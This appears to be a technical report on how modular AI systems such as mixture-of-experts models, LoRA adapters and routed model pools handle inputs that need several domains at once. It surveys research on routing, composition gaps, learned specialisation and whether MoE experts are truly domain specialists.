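# How modular AI systems with narrow specialists handle inputs that span several domains

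## What a modular system is, and what makes an input cross domains

A modular AI system divides its work among several components and runs only some of them, or weights them differently, for each input. The components may be small sub-networks inside one language model, whole models with different training data, or software agents with their own tools. The main advantages are that the system can have a large capacity while using little of it at a time, and that its builders can often add or replace one component without retraining the others. But if one component covers medicine and another covers tax law, it is not obvious how the system will handle a question that needs both.

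In this report, a domain is a set of inputs that share a subject or require the same skill, such as medicine, law or Python code. Whoever builds or tests the system draws the boundaries, which can be rather arbitrary. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with seven domains beyond general web text: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Reddit posts cover all kinds of subjects, but they form a separate domain because the company restricted access to its data in 2023. A question that crosses domains in one system may therefore fall within a single domain in another.

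### Three parts and one formula

Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, break these systems into modules, a routing function and an aggregation function. In plainer terms there are specialists, each trained or configured for one domain; a router, which determines the specialists that process an input and the weight each one gets; and a rule for combining their outputs. The commonest arrangement fits on one line:

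y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is the output of specialist i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that specialist, and y is the system's output. The router computes the weights from x, and every specialist with a non-zero weight processes x. The system then multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results. Pfeiffer and colleagues call routing "hard" when every weight is 0 or 1, and "soft" when the weights are fractions that sum to one. As a compromise, the router in many systems keeps the few largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

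In the formula, every specialist receives the same x, and none receives another's result. Applying the formula once can therefore blend two answers, but it cannot pass an intermediate finding from one specialist to the next. Systems that need to do this have to apply the formula repeatedly, by stacking layers or letting agents exchange messages.

The idea dates from the late 1980s. Robert Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton presented it at a summer school in 1988, and a year later Hampshire and Waibel described a system of this kind for tasks whose division into subtasks is known in advance. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) wanted to avoid the interference that arises when one network learns several subtasks and adjusting it for one makes it worse at another. They trained several small "expert" networks alongside a gating network, and penalised each expert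 for its own error on the whole answer instead of penalising the error of the experts' blended answer. This leads the gating network to tend to assign each training case to a single expert. On recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, different experts took over different pairs of vowels, and the mixtures reached the same test accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size, 90%, with about half as many passes through the training data. Each recording held only one vowel, so the experiment didn't test inputs that belong to two subtasks at once.

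Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned the mixture into a layer for use inside a larger language model, with up to thousands of experts, only a few of which run. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, finds the same three roles of router, experts and weighted combination in today's models.

### Four systems that fit the formula, more or less

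A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a modular system in exactly this sense. It is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. In this report, "expert" means only these sub-networks, except in the names of published methods. In the design of Shazeer and colleagues, the router multiplies the token's internal representation by a learned matrix, adds some random noise, keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights that sum to one. Because the router repeats this for every token, the method is called token-level routing. It can be very fine-grained. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 384 routed experts and uses 8 of them per token, which allows about 10¹⁶ different sets of eight in a layer. Usually nobody assigns experts to domains, so finding out what they specialise in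 requires studying the trained model. FlexOlmo is an exception, because Shi and colleagues trained each expert on one domain's data and only then combined their outputs with the same kind of weighted sum.

A set of adapters also fits, with one addition. A LoRA adapter (the name is short for low-rank adaptation) is a small change to a model's weights, trained for one task or domain and stored separately. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original weight matrix W frozen and learn two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted layer then uses W + BA. If W has 12,288 rows and as many columns, it holds about 151 million numbers; with a rank of 4, B and A together hold 98,304. For GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each new task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so that a hundred adapted versions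 take up about 354 gigabytes in place of 35 terabytes. With several adapters loaded at once, a layer can compute

y = Wx + Σᵢ gᵢ(x) BᵢAᵢx

which is the general formula plus a term Wx that is always present. That extra term is easy to overlook. A "medical" adapter rests on a base model that has probably read plenty about tax.

In a pool of separate models, the weighted sum usually reduces to one term. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, define model routing as a single decision that maps a query to one model from the pool, so one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Query-level routing is the general term for choosing one specialist, or one fixed blend, for a whole request. How often the system makes a routing decision appears to affect how experts specialise. According to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), one decision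 per input typically groups experts by topic or discourse structure, while one per token produces finer specialisation.

The formula only roughly describes an agent with sub-agents. A coordinating model reads the request, calls a tax agent, a medical agent or both, and writes an answer based on their reports. Its choice of agents corresponds to the weights, and the written answer takes the place of the sum. The model may also call the agents in sequence and include one agent's report in the next agent's input, so the limitation described above does not necessarily apply.

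### Mixed workloads and cross-domain inputs

Suppose a system has one tax specialist and one medical specialist. One user asks when a self-employed person has to file a return, and another asks what a continuous glucose monitor measures. Each question needs only one specialist, so the router only has to distinguish tax questions from medical ones. This is a mixed workload, a stream of inputs from several domains in which each input needs only one specialist.

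Now a pharmacist asks whether to charge sales tax on the glucose monitor. The answer depends on both medicine (what the device does and for whom) and law (how the statute defines an exempt device). This is a cross-domain input, a single input whose correct answer needs competence from at least two domains. A router that can pick only one specialist may have no right choice here, even if it was right every time on the first two questions. Even high accuracy on a mixed workload is therefore no evidence of how well a system handles cross-domain inputs, although people often cite it as such.

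Some tests fall in between. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) describes prompts that each contain a grade-school maths problem and a yes/no reading question, both of which must be answered. Compared with token-level routing, a router that chose one adapter for the whole prompt did better on the maths and considerably worse on the reading, which shows the drawback of making a single choice for an input that requires two skills. But neither answer depends on the other, so a few lines of code could split each prompt in half and turn the test back into a mixed workload, whereas the pharmacist's question can't be split this way.

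Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *XDomainBench*, a benchmark of scientific reasoning, with two separate settings. One is the number of domains a session combines, from one to four, and the other is how those domains depend on each other. They also weight the domains in each turn of a session, so crossing domains is a matter of degree. They point out that well-known science tests such as GPQA and SciBench test each field in isolation.

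An out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data used to train the router or the specialists, is different from both a mixed workload and a cross-domain input. The pharmacist's question might be out of distribution if the training data held tax questions and medical questions but never the two together. It might still be familiar if the tax specialist's data included a few hundred rulings on medical devices. A question about salvage rights over a sunken ship would also be out of distribution for this system, but because neither specialist covers its domain.

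The difference matters because the two cases need different remedies. Pfeiffer and colleagues give an example of a new combination. No annotated data exists for parsing sentences in Guaraní, a South American language, but researchers can train one module for the language and another for parsing, then combine them. In the sunken ship example, recombining the existing modules won't help because none of them has the required competence, so the system needs another specialist or a way to decline.

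Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, makes a corresponding distinction between two kinds of failure. Misrouting occurs when the system has a suitable specialist but the router picks another. In one of Mars's examples, a router might send a question about how "the net" handles a sudden load to a computer-science expert based on vocabulary alone, whatever kind of net the user meant. A coverage gap occurs when no specialist in the system suits the input.

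### The composition gap

To claim that a system does badly on combinations, one needs an expectation to compare it with. Let p_A be the system's accuracy on questions that need only domain A, p_B its accuracy on questions that need only domain B, and p_AB its accuracy on questions that need both. The composition gap is

p_A · p_B − p_AB

Suppose the system answers 90% of the tax questions and 80% of the medical questions correctly. If errors on the two parts of a combined question are independent, it should get both parts right 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). If it answers only 50% of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 22 percentage points.

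Assuming independence does no harm in this example but can cause serious errors in others. With part accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the share of questions with both parts right must lie between 0.70 and 0.80, however the errors are correlated, and 0.50 is well below that range. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.6, the range is 0.20 to 0.60. A measured 0.36 would then give a gap of zero, even if the errors always fell on the same questions, which would make the true expectation 0.60. The calculation also assumes that the tax half of a combined question is no harder than a tax question by itself, which the test's designer has to ensure.

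Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) use the same arithmetic with the sign reversed in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They chained pairs of grade-school maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other, and found that most language models scored below the product of their separate accuracies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, a model specialised in mathematics, scored above 80% on a benchmark of high-school competition problems but solved fewer than 60% of the chained grade-school ones. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to distraction by the extra text and weak reasoning on the dependent problem. These were individual models working within one domain, many of them without a router. A composition gap in a modular system is therefore weak evidence against modularity until someone compares it with the gap in a generalist, a single model trained on all the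 domains together.

A stricter method is also available, which is to count question by question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) does this with the "compositionality gap", a measure Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is the proportion of examples on which a model gets each of two steps right but their composition wrong. This method doesn't assume independence, but it requires testing both steps separately for every question.

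### The claim under test

The suspicion that modular systems fail on cross-domain inputs is really four claims:

1. Each specialist is competent in its own domain and in little else.
2. The router selects too few specialists for an input that needs several.
3. The combination rule cannot join the specialists' outputs into one correct answer.
4. Nothing in the system detects that the answer is unreliable.

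Mars argues for a similar set of claims and applies them to MoE models, pools of models, agents with tools, and systems that retrieve documents from specialised collections. In Mars's account, the router picks a specialist based on surface vocabulary, and that specialist then gives a fluent, confident answer from the wrong frame of reference. Mars argues by analogy with human experts who stray outside their field. The account is presented as theory, with no experiments, so it is best treated as a hypothesis, and some parts of it could hold up under test while others fail.

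A failure at any one of these points can give the pharmacist a wrong answer. The router may call only the tax specialist, which then guesses what the monitor is for. It may call both specialists, but the combination rule may average their outputs without passing the medical finding to the tax specialist. Even if routing and joining both work, the answer may depend on a fact that neither specialist learned, such as how the authorities have classified this type of device.

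Detection is slightly different, since a missing warning never makes a correct answer wrong, but it lets a wrong answer through when a warning would have sent the question to a generalist or a person. The usual router doesn't produce such a warning by itself. Its weights sum to one for every input, and in the standard formula (softmax), adding the same amount to every specialist's score leaves the weights unchanged. So weights of 0.5 and 0.5 can mean that both specialists suit the question or that neither does.

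The argument depends more on the claim that specialists are narrow than on its other claims. If the tax specialist can also recognize what a glucose monitor is, it hardly matters that the router selected no other specialist. Specialists may not be that narrow, because an adapter runs on top of its whole base model, and some MoE models, as Li describes, have shared experts that process every token.

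An experimenter cannot tell from a measured gap alone which of these points is at fault. Suppose the router calls both specialists on a fraction r of the combined questions, the combination rule succeeds on a fraction j of those where both parts are right, and every other question fails. Accuracy is then 0.72 × r × j, which is about 0.50 both when r = 0.69 and j = 1 and when r = 0.80 and j = 0.87. To tell such systems apart, the experimenter has to supply the output of one stage by hand and see whether the failure goes away.

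Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, did this for mathematics. They gave six language models a list of the intermediate steps for each of 354 problems, and then the same list with the correct answer to every step. Depending on the model, on 33–48% of the problems it could solve each step separately but never reached the final answer in eight attempts at each level of help. Excluding problems with suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%. These percentages come from a deliberately hard set, since the researchers chose the problems partly because a smaller model had failed on them in this way. But the six models included Llama-3.3-70B, a dense network with no router or specialists, and it too failed on problems whose steps it could solve separately.

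## Whether modules trained on known parts handle new combinations

Wang and colleagues could tell whether the steps or their combination was at fault because they had the correct answer to every step. But in a real language model, nobody can say which specialist ought to process a given token. Some researchers therefore use artificial tasks whose parts they write themselves. If eight known rules generate the data and the network has eight specialist modules, the ideal division of labour is one rule per module. An experimenter can build that division by hand and compare it with the one that training produces.

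In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked inside ordinary networks for groups of weights that serve a single function. They checked whether a network uses different groups for very different functions, and whether it reuses a group when the same function recurs. The groups they found in typical networks tended not to support solutions that carry over to new combinations, which gave some reason to doubt that training would find such solutions. The study left open whether networks with modules from the start would do better.

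### Ideal and learned specialisation

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, made the comparison on about 20,000 networks. In their simplest task, each example consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. Every rule has its own pair of coefficients, and the correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

A module that specialises in one rule needs to learn only two coefficients. Mittal and colleagues always used as many modules as rules and made all the rules equally common. They compared four designs, which differ in how much of the routing they have to learn during training.

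| Design | What sets the weight of each module |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing: a single network receives x and c and has no modules |
| Modular | A confidence score that each module computes from x and c |
| Modular-op | A separate router that receives only c |
| Ground-truth-modular | The label c itself, which gives weight 1 to the rule's own module and 0 to the rest |

The monolithic network is the generalist here. The modular design has to learn during training that x₁ and x₂ are irrelevant to the choice of module. These inputs can't affect the modular-op router's choice, but the router still has to learn which module should handle which rule. With enough capacity, the modular design can represent everything the ground-truth design can, so if it does worse, the cause is training rather than a limit on what the network can compute.

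The scores have to catch two faults. One is poor specialisation, where several modules share the work on every rule, and the other is collapse, where some modules go unused. Suppose that modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 never runs. The score for worst-case collapse is 1 − R · min p(m), where p(m) is module m's share of the work. It equals 1 here, the worst possible value, because module 3's share is zero. One of the specialisation scores is

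S = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the rule reveals about which module is active. S is 0 for a perfect one-to-one assignment and 1 if the modules run at random. The example has 1.5 bits of mutual information out of a possible 2, so S = 0.25, which looks respectable for a network with a quarter of its modules unused. A random router has the opposite profile, with no collapse and the worst possible specialisation, so neither score is much use alone. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), which trains modules to specialise without a learned router, still pairs mutual information with a count of the modules in use.

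The ground-truth design performed best in most of the comparisons. Modular networks generally beat monolithic ones, but often by a small margin, and when there were only a few rules the monolithic networks were about as good or sometimes better. As the number of rules rose from 2 to 32, learned specialisation fell further behind the ideal, even though good specialisation would have helped most when there were many rules. Giving the router only the rule label improved accuracy but barely improved specialisation, and some modules still went unused. Every training step used fresh data, so a shortage of examples can't explain the shortfall.

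These results are better evidence about specialisation than about combination. Each example in the simplest task follows one rule, so the test is a mixed workload, and the "out-of-distribution" tests used numbers with a larger spread or sequences of a different length. A version for recurrent networks is closer to cross-domain inputs, because the rule can change at every point in a sequence and each rule acts on the state left by the previous one. But Mittal and colleagues drew the rules at random at each point and didn't hold back any combination for the test.

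### What a dataset needs before modules can specialise

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examines why training misses the ideal division, using linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. In its running example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. The input gives the object's size, shape and colour, each with two possible values, and its position, which has a separate input for each object. The output is a series of left and right turns, plus one action unique to the object. Either the features or the position is enough to determine the turns, so a network can learn the general relation between features and turns, memorise the turns for each position, or do some of both. All of these fit the training data, but only the general relation carries over to an object that was not in it.

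Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation as identifying and learning a part of the dataset that has lower rank than the whole. Rank here is the number of linearly independent examples a linear network needs to learn a relation. The whole dataset has rank 8 because every object has its own position input, so the network must train on all eight objects. The relation between features and turns has rank 3. Three objects chosen at random are enough to learn it with a probability of 57%, and four with a probability of 91%. A network that learned this relation in isolation would therefore very likely get the turns right for all eight objects after training on half of them.

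The main result is that a dense network never learns a systematic mapping on any dataset in the family, although it could represent one. Gradient descent learns the correlations in the data as a set of patterns, and the pattern that links features to turns also involves the positions and the unique actions, so a network that learns the useful link learns the others too. Using a separate module for the turns solves only part of the problem if that module still receives the positions. The mapping becomes systematic only when one module receives just the features and produces just the turns, while another handles the positions and the unique actions.

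"Never" should be read carefully, because the definition counts any influence of position, however small. For example, with three binary features and three copies of the position code at unit strength, a dense network trained on all eight objects draws 8/11 of the signal for each turn from the features and 3/11 from the position. The theorem therefore rules out a clean separation, but not all useful generalisation.

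Jarvis and colleagues then tried non-linear networks on Compositional MNIST, in which three handwritten digits stand side by side. The network has to label each digit and, using a thousand separate outputs, the whole number from 0 to 999. In a dense network, the error on the digits remained linked to the error on the whole numbers. When the researchers split the network into two halves, one per type of label, the half that labelled digits reached nearly zero error on both training and test images. None of the other mappings generalised well. The researchers chose this split themselves and leave open how a network could find it.

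The condition on the data is strict. The only consistent correlation that reaches a module must be the one it is supposed to learn. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module for the colour red. If many of the red images also contain a Ferrari logo, the module may come to detect Ferraris, and it will then do badly at finding a red ball. Similarly, a tax specialist whose training data mentioned glucose monitors only in exempt sales might learn the device's name instead of the rule.

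Modular systems can sometimes discover the right parts. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues identified theoretical conditions for this in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, a 2024 conference paper. When those conditions held, systems trained on many related tasks learned modular solutions that generalised to new combinations in several complex environments.

### New combinations of images

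Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, tried to train modules to divide the labour instead of building the division in. In their Compositional CIFAR-10 task, each input joins up to eight small photographs, and the network has to assign each photograph to one of ten classes, such as cat, airplane or ship. In one variant, no combination of classes in the test set occurs in the training set.

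Their learning rule runs before ordinary training. It adjusts which aspects of the input each module receives, favouring choices that let the model fit the data with small weights. The reasoning is that a module fits the data more easily when it receives the right part of the input. The table gives accuracy per photograph for inputs of six photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Ordinary test | Unseen class combinations |
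|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 42.92% | 42.56% |
| Modular, ordinary training | 45.66% | 45.26% |
| Modular, new learning rule | 50.49% | 49.90% |

The modular networks did better on unseen combinations, and the learning rule improved results more than the architecture did. But every network scored less than one percentage point lower on unseen combinations than on the ordinary test, where roughly 63% of the combinations had probably occurred in training (there were a million training inputs and a million possible combinations). So the modular networks did better because they were better at picking out and recognising the photographs in general, which had little to do with whether the combination was new.

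The task is also forgiving, since each input splits into six independent questions. The modules share the weights of a single classifier and differ in which part of the input they receive, so they aren't specialists in different subjects. The best network's accuracy of 49.90% per photograph is still low. If errors were independent, it would get all six right on only about 1.5% of inputs.

A modular architecture alone wasn't reliably an advantage. On a regression task made of sine waves, monolithic networks beat modular ones that had only ordinary training. On a non-linear variant, the modular networks did better, with a test loss of 0.555 after ordinary training and 0.393 with the new rule, compared with 1.302 for the monolithic network. Boopathy and colleagues show that, in theory, the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, while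 the number a suitable modular network needs on a modular task doesn't depend on that dimension. Their experiments fell short of this, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising modular networks in high dimensions.

### Extrapolation when the division is correct

The clearest success for modules comes from a study of December 2025. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks on functions of the form

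f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ each take a single variable. Their main example is a bell-shaped surface, exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)), for which ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic and χ is an exponential. The training points lay inside the unit circle where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test points where the signs differ. Every value of x₁ and every value of x₂ can therefore occur in training, and only the pairing is new.

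The modular network processed x₁ and x₂ in separate blocks and then joined the results. A fully connected network had no such separation, and a bottleneck network resembled the modular one except that its first hidden layer received both inputs. The modular network's error was nearly the same in the new quadrants as in the training quadrants, while the other two networks had much higher error in the new ones. Those two came close to the correct function only when the training region covered the whole circle. Since the bottleneck network also failed, the modular network's advantage must have come from separating the inputs, not from the bottleneck.

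Qian and colleagues also plotted the output of each block. The blocks had learned quadratic functions, up to a scale factor and an added constant, so they had recovered the true components instead of memorising outputs. The result also held when the components were sinusoids with random frequencies and the training and test points lay in random patches.

This didn't always work, because two or three networks out of 20 found a different solution. In its simplest form, that solution uses x² for positive inputs and −x² for negative ones, with an outer function that ignores the sign of the sum. It gives exactly the right answer wherever the two inputs have the same sign. At (0.6, −0.6), however, the two terms cancel, and the output is 1 instead of about 0.24. No amount of further data from the training quadrants would reveal this error.

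In these tests, too, the experimenters decided how to divide the task. Qian and colleagues also got a fully connected network to discover the division by adding a penalty on the product of a neuron's activity and its outgoing weights, but this method can require a lot of data. They estimate that a task with D independent functions needs a number of examples proportional to D · m^D, where m is the number that one function needs. With m = 10, going from two functions to four raises D · m^D from 200 to 40,000. A learner that knew the division beforehand could learn the task from about m examples.

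### What ordinary networks do with more varied data

Work since 2025 has weakened the older conclusion that handling new combinations requires built-in modules. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that standard networks generalise to new combinations when the data and model are large enough and the training data sufficiently cover the space of tasks.

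*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports accuracy drops of 27–95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts. More data of the same kind wasn't enough to remove these drops, but a greater variety of combinations in training helped. In the networks that generalised well, the representations were close to linear, with different concepts along directions at right angles to one another. The paper shows that, with this structure, two combinations per concept value are enough in theory for perfect generalisation. An ordinary network can therefore learn to keep concepts apart without physically separate modules.

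Training on the parts alone doesn't seem to be enough. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes experiments on language models that have to chain elementary skills. The models could use a skill in deeper, unseen combinations only after being trained on other combinations that included it. The same was true of the mechanisms that determine which intermediate results a model reuses. When the researchers removed one such mechanism from reinforcement learning, performance on unseen combinations fell, and adding back combinations that contained the mechanism largely restored it. Shallow combinations helped more than deep ones. These results are discouraging for a system of specialists, because training separately on medicine and on tax law provides no such combinations. Adapters that each hold one of two linked facts could have a similar problem.

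### Narrow skills that need broad data

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a case where, unlike in the examples so far, a network can't learn a narrow skill from narrow data. The task is parity, or deciding whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd. In each of four simple subtasks, the network computes the parity of a different group of four bits, and in the composite task it computes the parity of all 16.

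When the training data contained the simple subtasks and the composite task in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it, although they had up to five times as many composite examples. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks first compute the four small parities and then take the parity of the results, instead of learning the 16-bit problem directly.

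They call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad corpus of text. The result shows that narrow training can fail, but not how often. It also seems to conflict with the result of Jarvis and colleagues, who want each module to receive as little as possible. The two cases differ in what the extra material contains, because the simple parities are components of the target skill, while the positions in the maze are a shortcut around it. A medical textbook probably contains many components and many shortcuts, and nobody can sort them in advance.

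Most builders avoid the problem by starting from a general model and narrowing it. Michaud and colleagues also studied this approach and found that skills don't sit in separable parts of the network. They trained small networks on two composite skills, then removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover one skill. A little retraining often brought back some of the other skill too, though this varied a lot with the random starting point. Adding a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero did separate the skills in these small networks.

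They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, removing components at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed to matter least for Python. If the model has a distinct set of "Python neurons", their method didn't find it. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know how narrow the models had become. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that specialists made from general models are truly narrow.

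### Where real domains differ

In most of these experiments, someone knew the number of parts and the boundaries between them. Some practical systems have similar information. *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a router over LoRA adapters, each trained separately on a dataset for one domain. The system scored 81.0 on remote sensing and 66.6 on medical imaging, matching or slightly exceeding the researchers' oracle. But the test again used a mixed workload.

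The pharmacist's question about the glucose monitor is one sentence, with no labels marking its medical and legal parts. Words that domains share, like "net" in Mars's example, are an unreliable guide to the domain. Many of the other words belong to no particular domain, and the number of domains depends on who builds the system.

Qian and colleagues tested a simple version of this situation. In one experiment, two of the four functions depended on blends of two inputs, so the true parts no longer matched the inputs one to one. With their penalty, the network learned the blend in its first layer and kept the four parts separate after that. But the blend was the same 45-degree rotation of two numbers in every example, whereas how much a word in a sentence has to do with tax or medicine depends on the words around it.

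## What the experts inside a mixture-of-experts language model specialise in

In most MoE language models, the experts and the router are trained together on ordinary text, and any division of labour is a by-product of learning to predict the next token. It is therefore an open question whether each expert is competent in one domain and little else, as the argument about cross-domain failure assumes. Researchers studied this a good deal in 2026 and variously described the experts as domain specialists, generalists, specialists in tiny tasks, or performing several unrelated tasks. Some of these conflicting descriptions are of the same model.

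### Why training scatters a domain over many experts

A router left to itself tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the rest stay undertrained. Builders usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write it as

L = n Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where n is the number of experts the router can choose from, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Training then minimises the ordinary prediction loss plus a small multiple of L.

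Suppose a layer has eight experts, two for each of four domains that include medicine and tax, and each token goes to one expert. If a batch of training text contains the four domains in equal amounts, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/8, and L = 8 × 8 × 1/64 = 1, the value for perfectly even use. If the batch contains only medical text, two experts get half the tokens each and L = 8 × 2 × 1/4 = 4. The router treats medical text the same way in both batches, but the penalty is higher in the second, and the router can reduce it by sending some medical tokens to the tax experts.

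Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that balancing a small batch forces tokens from one subject onto many experts, because a single text mostly keeps to one subject and a small batch therefore contains few subjects. The effect depends on how much text the load-balancing loss covers. In large training runs, each group of processors often computes the loss on its own few documents because this requires less communication. According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that models balanced in this way used the same experts whatever the topic. Computing the loss over a much larger batch, as the Qwen3 developers did, removes much of the pressure to spread each subject across many experts.

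Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also give a mathematical version. They write the hidden state of each token (its internal representation) as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. A router that comes close to minimising a simplified balancing loss must give μ nearly the same score for every expert. Equal additions to the scores cancel out, so whatever the tokens have in common, such as the subject matter in a batch of medical text, has little effect on which experts the router chooses.

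The proof assumes small router scores, and real training optimises for prediction as well as balance. Still, the router suppressed the shared direction in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but not in Trinity-Mini, whose builders balanced the load without this loss. The two models also differ in other aspects of training.

### The same experts for every subject

If experts were domain specialists, questions about law and questions about biology should activate different ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, checked this in three models: OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first two have 64 routed experts in each layer and the third has 128. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, which the researchers grouped into nine domains. For each question they recorded the router's weights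 at the last token, then averaged the weights over each domain and listed the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number of routed experts the model uses per token (six for DeepSeek and eight for the others). They compared the lists for two domains, A and B, with the Jaccard similarity

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The overall value was about 0.87 in all three models. With lists of eight, this means that two domains typically share more than seven experts. Two lists drawn at random from 64 experts would share about one, for a similarity of roughly 0.07.

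A second score, the Gini coefficient, measures how unequally the router distributes weight. If cᵢ is the average weight of expert i over all domains and E is the number of experts, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2E Σᵢ cᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all experts get the same weight and approaches 1 if a few get nearly everything. It was 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek and 0.95 for Qwen. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that larger pools of experts seem to strengthen the dominance of a few. But a model that always used the same k of its E experts equally would score 1 − k/E, which is 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 for these models. The differences between the models therefore mostly reflect the share of experts each one leaves idle per token, and the Gini coefficient adds little to the Jaccard result.

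Wang, Xu and colleagues call the recurring group a "standing committee". Its members must be among the top k experts in more than 80% of the domains and balance a high average rank with a steady one. Committees had one to five members per layer and received up to 70% of the routing weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many other experts. When the researchers suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to 12% or less in the layers they highlight, and the model gave no answer in more than a third of cases. They didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other, equally busy experts, so the damage may not be specific to committees.

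The choice of the last token is a more serious problem, because in a multiple-choice prompt that token is probably part of the fixed wording that ends every question, whatever its subject. A second test used ordinary web text but grouped it by language instead of subject.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* describes a case where a measurement of this kind would mislead. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon activated identical experts as the model read them, but the patterns diverged as it wrote its answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers increased the loss by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on generated answers. So experts that look dispensable at the end of the prompt can matter a few hundred tokens later. An ERNIE model without special training in reasoning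 showed no comparable effect.

The paper's main argument is about geometry. If h is a token's hidden state and P is the router's matrix, then for any two tokens

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

This is the simplest form of the bound. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter one that focuses on the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, so they tend to go to the same experts. But P can also map very different hidden states to similar scores, so an expert may receive tokens with nothing obvious in common. On this account, a standing committee probably reflects something the hidden states share, such as syntax.

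The geometric argument allows for domain experts, and the paper accepts that they appear in comparisons of whole datasets. In five models, web pages about mathematics and general web pages had different hidden states and used different experts. The pattern broke down at a finer scale. The researchers took solutions to 30 competition problems from 60 different models and examined which experts three MoE models used to process them. Solutions to the same problem from different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems. The model that wrote a solution apparently affected expert use as much as the problem did. Since all the problems were mathematical, though, the result is of little use for judging how far apart mathematics and law are.

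### Evidence for domain experts

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for domain experts by intervening in the routing. They first identified the tokens with the most influence on a model's loss in text from a domain D, and called these domain-specific. Then they gave each expert e the score

P(e | D) · [P(S | e) − P(C | e)]

Here P(e | D) is how often text from the domain activates the expert, and the other two terms are the shares of domain-specific and common tokens among those it processes. Tripling the router's weight for the top-ranked expert improved all ten models by 3% to 45% on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In a larger test on four models and four subjects, boosting more experts raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

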